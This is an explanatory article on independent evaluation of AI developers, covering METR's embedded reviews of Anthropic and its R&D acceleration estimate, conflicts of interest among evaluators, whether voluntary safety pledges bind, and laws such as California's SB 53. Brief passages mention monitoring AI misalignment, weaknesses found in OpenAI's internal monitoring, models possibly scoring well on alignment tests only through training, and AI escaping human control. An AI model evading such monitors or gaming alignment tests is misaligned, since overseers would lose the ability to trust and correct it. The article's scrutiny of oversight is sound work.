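|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Three METR staff | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people; no payment, but free tokens |
| Scope | One section of Anthropic's August risk report | How much AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic |
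| Method | A critique of Anthropic's written argument | Analysis of internal data, plus about 15 interviews with staff |
| Access | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI, over eleven weeks |
| Integrity of the process | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it redacted nothing | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
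| Review by readers | METR's reasoning is public in full | Readers can follow the benchmark analysis but not the redacted evidence |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work on the October review as "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions, so readers get everything METR wanted to say, despite the veto. The review's weakness is that if Anthropic had left an inconvenient fact out of its internal report, the reviewers would probably not have known.

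METR learned far more for the acceleration assessment than it had for the October review, but the public got a smaller share of what it learned. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw performance data for unreleased models and results from employee surveys, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

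METR partly addressed this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers of the assessment can at least see where information is missing, which they often can't in a company's own system card.

On the Brundage scale, the access in the acceleration assessment looks like AAL-2, but METR investigated only one question rather than the company's risks as a whole. The October review is closer to AAL-1. These gradings are rough, and METR is not a disinterested authority on the scale because three of its staff helped write the proposal.

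### How sure is "about twice as fast"?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, those with a clear right answer or goal. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, which implies that some were unconvinced. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

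Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives the main results.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
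| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

A reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before, because every estimate in the table is above 1. The evidence for a doubling is weaker. The main analysis supports it, but analyzing the same data differently gives anything from a barely noticeable increase to almost a tripling. METR's confidence also rests partly on evidence readers can't see, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

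METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, an 80% share would mean that AI added 0.8 and that Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

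The inside access changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), compared the estimate with a figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published in an earlier system card. Adding newer internal models raised that figure to about 1.9. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress had jumped once, when the Mythos line appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models, which outsiders could not have tested as products on sale, make that argument untenable.

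How far to trust METR on the hidden evidence depends on its record and incentives. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. When Anthropic planned revisions, METR published a second review alongside the original but recommended that readers use the original, which covered the report as METR first received it. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have been tempted to publish only the second review.

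Mowshowitz also says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, the evidence changed their minds rather than just confirming what they already believed.

It is less clear how much credit Anthropic deserves for leaving the conclusion unredacted. METR's estimate was less reassuring than the company's August statement that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", so Anthropic evidently did not use its redactions to hide the disagreement. But as Brinsa points out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A finding of rapid acceleration supported that argument. A finding that hurt both Anthropic's reputation and its public message would better test its tolerance for unwelcome conclusions.

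The news story that many people saw included little of this. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, said "an independent monitoring group" had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That summarizes the estimate fairly, but readers can't tell from "independent" what terms the group worked under. A fuller version could read: "METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic gave access to but did not pay, estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative."

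The assessment doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are safe. METR dealt with catastrophic risk in its separate review of the August risk report, published on the same day. For that review, METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

### The October terms and the reasons for secrecy

On October 15, while the acceleration work was still going on, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The announcement followed a promise Amodei made in September. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

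春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six METR evaluators can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems to nearly the same extent as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic provides their computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

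Readers benefit from Anthropic losing its veto, because the company can no longer prevent a critical review from being published. But it can still redact the evidence from a review, as the acceleration assessment showed. Readers of future METR reports on Anthropic will therefore learn more from the redaction note than from knowing that Anthropic had no veto.

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything its evaluators see because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training methods, is commercially sensitive. For the acceleration assessment, it said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

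This explanation is plausible, because evidence about what makes Anthropic's research faster is what rivals would most want, and spreading it could speed up the whole industry. But almost any detail about how a company works could help a competitor a little, so the same explanation could be used to justify removing a lot of information that is merely awkward. Outsiders can't tell how often that happened, though they do know that METR read the removed material and stood by its own conclusions.

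Legislators could see more evidence than the public does. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A committee could read the unredacted evidence in private, which would address most of the concern about competitors, but the committee would still need experts to interpret it.

A sharper objection is that Anthropic granted the access and can take it away. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors have a legal right to be there, so a bank can't remove them when it dislikes their findings.

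Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the new terms, and the right to publish addresses part of the complaint. Someone who can report a problem to the public has some influence even without the power to order a change. Outsiders can't be sure METR can use that influence against Anthropic's wishes until it publishes something the company badly wants to keep quiet. If METR ever leaves, a reporter should ask both sides who ended the arrangement and why.

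### When the client pays

Anthropic has also hired a commercial evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

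Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. One client's fees are unlikely to matter much to such a large firm as a whole, but they could matter a great deal to the unit that does the work. Because both the fee and its other business give Accenture reasons to stay quiet about problems, a finding that embarrassed Anthropic would be strong evidence, while a clean report would be weaker evidence.

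Investors around the world rely on financial audits paid for by the companies being audited, and defenders of letting AI companies pay their evaluators can cite this as a precedent. The comparison is useful, but financial auditing became tolerably trustworthy because governments regulated the relationship between auditors and the companies that pay them, often after a disaster.

Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from it in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

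AI evaluators have no equivalent of this board. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They also call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Anthropic acknowledged in its Accenture announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

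An experiment with pollution auditors suggests that such rules can matter a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

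The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that the source of the fee was the main problem. The auditors also measured something with an agreed definition, so a false reading was much easier to catch than a generous judgement about an AI model would be. Still, the result supports asking for random assignment and repeat checks, not just a declaration that the evaluator is independent.

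METR relies on donors instead of charging AI companies a fee. It reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Donor funding removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access. Of the 15 model evaluations listed on its risk assessment page, METR did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. An evaluator that wants to test an American company's strongest model before release needs that company's permission, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

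Anthropic has so far kept working with METR despite its criticism. In May, METR called the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, and in August, METR staff began work inside the company. Other companies might react differently, and METR's willingness to publish criticism may have made it more valuable to Anthropic as a reviewer.

Personal ties are harder to remove than fees. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but disclosure does not remove the conflict.

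Applying the accountants' rules strictly might also exclude almost everyone qualified to do the work. People who understand the most advanced models have often worked at the companies that build them, or have friends there. A newspaper that quotes METR on Anthropic can mention the ties in a clause, as it would for any expert, and look for a second evaluator with different ties.

### Few evaluators and young methods

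The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the acceleration assessment, and they had eleven weeks to understand the research of a company with thousands of employees. During the same months, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and wrote two other reviews of Anthropic. It also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after a three-week exercise with a colleague from Redwood Research. When a few specialists do so much of the outside evaluation, a mistake or shared assumption at one organisation can affect what the public believes about several companies.

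More money should help, but an evaluator can raise funds faster than it can train experts. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A reporter can ask what an evaluator's staff have tested before, and whether another team could repeat the test and get the same result.

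Secrets can also leak from outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Such incidents give companies a legitimate reason to restrict what information evaluators can take away. Making evaluators work on the company's own computers reduces the risk of theft but makes them more dependent on the company for their tools.

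Better funding and security would not solve the problem of method. Cotra, giving a personal opinion and not METR's, warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Cotra's main complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) is that companies seldom make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Anthropic's August report, which makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, is a partial exception. But auditors still have no agreed measurement they could repeat to check a claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely".

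Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against its bank statements under rules both sides know, but Cotra finds no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to do well on those benchmarks. Until the methods improve, an outside evaluator's findings are most useful on narrower questions, such as whether a survey supports the company's conclusion or whether a monitoring system catches the actions it is supposed to.

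## Testing whether a commitment binds

Even a thorough outside evaluation describes a company at one point in time. Many safety claims are promises about the future, such as to test the next model, to stop if that model proves too dangerous, or to spend a certain amount on research. No one can check such a promise when a company makes it, but readers can judge from the wording how easily the company could get out of it later.

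A binding commitment is a promise with a clear trigger and a consequence that the company cannot waive on its own. Hardly any voluntary promises fully meet that standard, so it is more useful to find out where a promise falls short. The examples in this table are invented.

| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger measurable? | "If the risk becomes unacceptable" | "If the model scores above 60% on this named test" |
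| Is there a date? | "In the coming months" | "By March 1" |
| Who decides whether the trigger has been met? | The executives who want to release the model | An outside body that sees the results |
| Who can waive the promise? | The same executives, in private | Nobody in the company |
| What happens on breach? | Nothing | A regulator can fine the company, or customers can cancel |
| Can the company rewrite it quietly? | A new page replaces the old one | The company gives 30 days' notice and keeps old versions online |

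A commitment's trigger can look firm and still exclude most of what a company does. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety promises seven companies made to the US government in July 2023. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so they didn't apply if a signer's next model only equalled GPT-4. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signer's own best.

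Precise commitments also have drawbacks. A company that ties a promise to one test score may later find that the test was too easy, or that models can reach that score without being dangerous. A vague trigger is therefore not proof of bad faith, but it matters much more who decides whether it has been met.

A commitment that does well on all the other questions may still not bind a company that is free to rewrite it. The company could delete a promise the day before it falls due and avoid keeping it without ever breaking it, so outsiders need to be able to spot such changes.

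### Comparing the old text with the new

A reader can start with the company's change log, if it keeps one, and then get the old text from the company's site or from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Most word processors can compare the old and current texts and mark every added or deleted word. In a long policy, searching for verbs first saves time, because revisions often replace "will" and "commit" with "may", "aim" and "intend".

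A change log is the company's own account of its edits, and it can omit some of them. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework with a list of changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list left out the removal of a requirement to test fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular job. In January 2024, OpenAI said a revision of its usage policies made them clearer. The news site The Intercept compared the versions and found that the new one had dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses.

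The date of a change can matter as much as its content. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft of model weights by some insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic disclosed the change, and a reporter who compared the two dates could have asked whether the upcoming release prompted it.

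The Wayback Machine copies pages at irregular intervals, so if the copies from May 3 and May 20 differ, the company changed the page sometime in those 17 days. A missing passage may have moved to another page. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such edits, noticed that Anthropic had taken its 2023 White House commitments off its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section to make that clear. A reporter could accurately write that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website, but not that it had dropped them.

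### What became of the 2023 White House promises

By July 2024, 16 companies had made those commitments, which ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording, and looked for evidence that each company had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

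The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed only five months before the evidence cutoff, came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Since both groups had more than 15 months to act, Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' usual practices were already closer to the promises. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the promise changed what a company did.

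The researchers counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore means they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise without disclosing it. The companies had not agreed to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Nondisclosure is a likelier explanation for low scores on some promises than on others.

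| Commitment | Average score | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and pictures | 92% | Too generous, since companies that made neither usually got full credit; the eight that did make them averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Probably a real gap, because a secret reward attracts nobody |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Possibly silence, because details of the security could help thieves |

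Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for securing model weights. The paper's reported average of 22.9% for this commitment can't be right. There were three indicators, and none of the other five companies met more than two. Even if all five had met two, the average would have been 21%.

The need for secrecy does not fully excuse the scores of zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators with public documents, apparently without making theft easier. A company could at least confirm that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, which only Anthropic had done.

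Some of the promises were too vague to grade well. Companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, for example, and Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show a company had kept them, and suggest that signers publish a report after six months.

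### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A promise stated as a percentage can be measured only if people know what it is a percentage of. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Compute is computing power, a scarce resource in AI research.

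That sentence has several possible meanings, which imply very different amounts of computing power. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and tripled its supply every year. A fifth of everything it owned in each of the four years would equal 800 units used for a year. A fifth of the original supply, reserved for all four years, would equal 80. A single year's use of that fifth, spread over four years, would equal 20. The phrase "to date" suggests one of the smaller figures, but a reader who remembered only "20% of its computing power for safety" would have imagined the largest.

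In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that the team never got close to 20%. The same people said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the share.

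Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still argue that it has time. It could also argue that alignment work by other teams counts. The promise had a number and an end date, but only OpenAI could measure whether it was being kept. If OpenAI had reported the computing power used every three months, in a stated unit, outsiders could have seen within half a year whether there was a shortfall.

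### The Seoul frameworks

Companies did better with a promise to publish something by a fixed date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had listed frameworks from 12 of the 20.

| | On METR's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
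| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

If a signer is missing from the list, that is a reason to call the company, but it doesn't prove a broken promise, because the company may have published a document that METR doesn't count as a framework. A company on the list may also have published its framework late. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft that applied only to future models, and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline and published the finished policy in August.

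The signers had also agreed that their frameworks would include a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anyone can use METR's breakdown of the twelve frameworks to check which ones set conditions for this. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, and Cohere, Magic and Nvidia set none for halting a release. Six of the 20 signers have published conditions for both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

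So the deadline got companies to publish documents, even with no penalty for missing it, probably because anyone could see which companies had published. It was much less effective at getting them to promise to stop, which would cost a company far more to keep.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of that kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would stop until the safeguards caught up. The exceptions grew in successive versions.

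| Version | What Anthropic promised | Exception for what others do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet its own safety rules | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe |
| October 2024 | To restrict or withhold models that lacked the required safeguards | If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements |
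| February 2026 | To delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | The promise applies only if Anthropic is ahead |

Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic's duty to stop depended on its own models and safeguards. Since February 2026 it has also depended on the competition and on beliefs that outsiders cannot observe. If Anthropic thinks a rival is level with it, the condition for stopping is not met, however dangerous Anthropic's models are. The new policy also added the regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do.

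Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that the science of testing was too weak to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

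Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen an early draft, found the change understandable but took it as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without fixed thresholds to set off an alarm.

The argument about competitors has some force, because the public may be no safer if one careful company stops and several careless ones continue. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing hurts the company. People who joined, funded or praised Anthropic because of the pledge got less than they had reason to expect, even though the company had always kept the right to revise it. In Anthropic's favor, it announced the change openly, and leaving in place a pledge its leaders no longer intended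 to keep would have misled the public more.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. These are four of the six companies that had rules for halting both development and release. The reviewers called it "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so their finding is worth checking against the documents.

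OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. METR's December 2025 page records Meta's statement that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Readers can compare that statement with Meta's current framework.

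If these exceptions let every company relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful company can free all the others to relax theirs. A company that has weakened its promise may still pause. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, although its framework gave it more discretion than before.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and senior executives of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among them.

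*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

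The accord contained no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which had formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The table applies the six questions to the December agreement, using the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

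| Question | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the trigger measurable? | Partly. Anyone can tell whether a company has named an auditor, but "robust" controls could mean almost anything |
| Is there a date? | Yes: December 31 for an internal team, an auditor and a roadmap for technical controls; January 31 for minimum internal standards and, as an aim, a board committee meeting |
| Who decides? | Mainly the companies, which write the standards and whose boards review compliance |
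| Who can waive it? | Each company, since the pledges are voluntary |
| What happens on breach? | Bad publicity and perhaps an angry White House, but no legal penalty |
| Can the companies rewrite it quietly? | Not the accord, which Trump published, but they could more easily change their own internal standards |

The dates are an improvement on 2023, when the White House set up no way to track what the signers did. But most of them mark the start of the work. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They also have no deadline for publishing anything.

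The order of the deadlines is also odd. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. It would still meet every deadline if its board committee then reviewed the controls on January 31, the day they took effect, without an auditor's report.

Even the board meeting is optional, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The description of the auditor's job also changed between September, when the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, and December, when the companies agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety". This may just be loose drafting, but the two jobs are different, and a reporter can ask each company which one its contract specifies.

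Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Anthropic, for example, had been working with METR for months, so a signed contract with an outside evaluator would reveal little new about the company. Such a contract would reveal more about a signer that had never let outsiders examine its controls.

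Signers can also keep the promise in different ways. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the omission is easy to confirm. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls and still announce that it had an outside auditor.

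An audit that finds problems might not lead a company to fix them. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. Bogen wanted an obligation to fix what the testers find and a clear statement of who is responsible for fixing it. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to ensure that problems are fixed, but no outsider can compel it to. The signers accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

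Outsiders can at least examine the accord this way. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its voluntary framework for pre-release vetting of new models and would share the details only with selected companies. If a company announces that it passed this vetting, outsiders can't tell what it had to do.

On January 1, each of the six companies should be able to say who its auditor is, on what terms the auditor works, when it will report, and where the roadmap is. In February, a reporter can ask whether the board committee met and what it had read beforehand. Until then, a fair summary would be: "Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The agreement is voluntary, and it sets no date for the auditors to finish their work."

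## When a safety claim has legal force

Nobody can fine a company for missing the deadlines in the White House accord. But if a large developer puts the same promise in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state's attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. A false statement about safety can also violate consumer or securities law, even if no AI law covers it. To tell whether a claim has legal force, an outsider needs to know what it is about, where the company made it and who can sue.

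### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, is readable without a lawyer. The law covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. On such a company's website, an outsider should find:

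- a safety framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the company's own use of its models;
- a justification for any material change to the framework, within 30 days of the change;
- a report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release, with summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part (a system card can serve);
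- a description of any redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows.

The company must keep the redacted material for five years, so investigators may be able to see it later. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. The public has no right to see these summaries or incident reports, though the office will publish an anonymised report each year from 2027.

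SB 53 also forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks either. These rules apply to any statement, so a company can break them in a blog post or an interview as easily as in an official document. They exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But the law has no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its framework, which gives lawyers a reason to keep precise promises out of the framework.

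The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers only cases where a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, because an AI helps with weapons, commits crimes without human supervision or escapes control. The law therefore doesn't cover the claim "Our chatbot is safe for teenagers," even if it is false. A "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified, even though it made headlines.

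Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption when they amended the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its current safety framework, but the company may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with California law in mind, so a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework may not carry the same legal duty. Reporters can ask OpenAI which of its promises it accepts as binding under SB 53.

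An early dispute shows how much can depend on wording. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards on such models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI rejected the accusation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project could publish its accusation but not take it to court, and the state appears to have imposed no penalty under SB 53 so far.

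### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar in its final form to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nothing a company does in 2026 can violate it.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter, at least as written. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them, and makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

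A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses still has to obey the Act. Companies that signed the safety chapter send the Commission a safety framework, along with a detailed report on each of their most powerful models. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only when that helps to assess or reduce risk.

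| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Misleading statements | To anyone, about catastrophic risk | False statements by large developers | False information given to the Commission on request |
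| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
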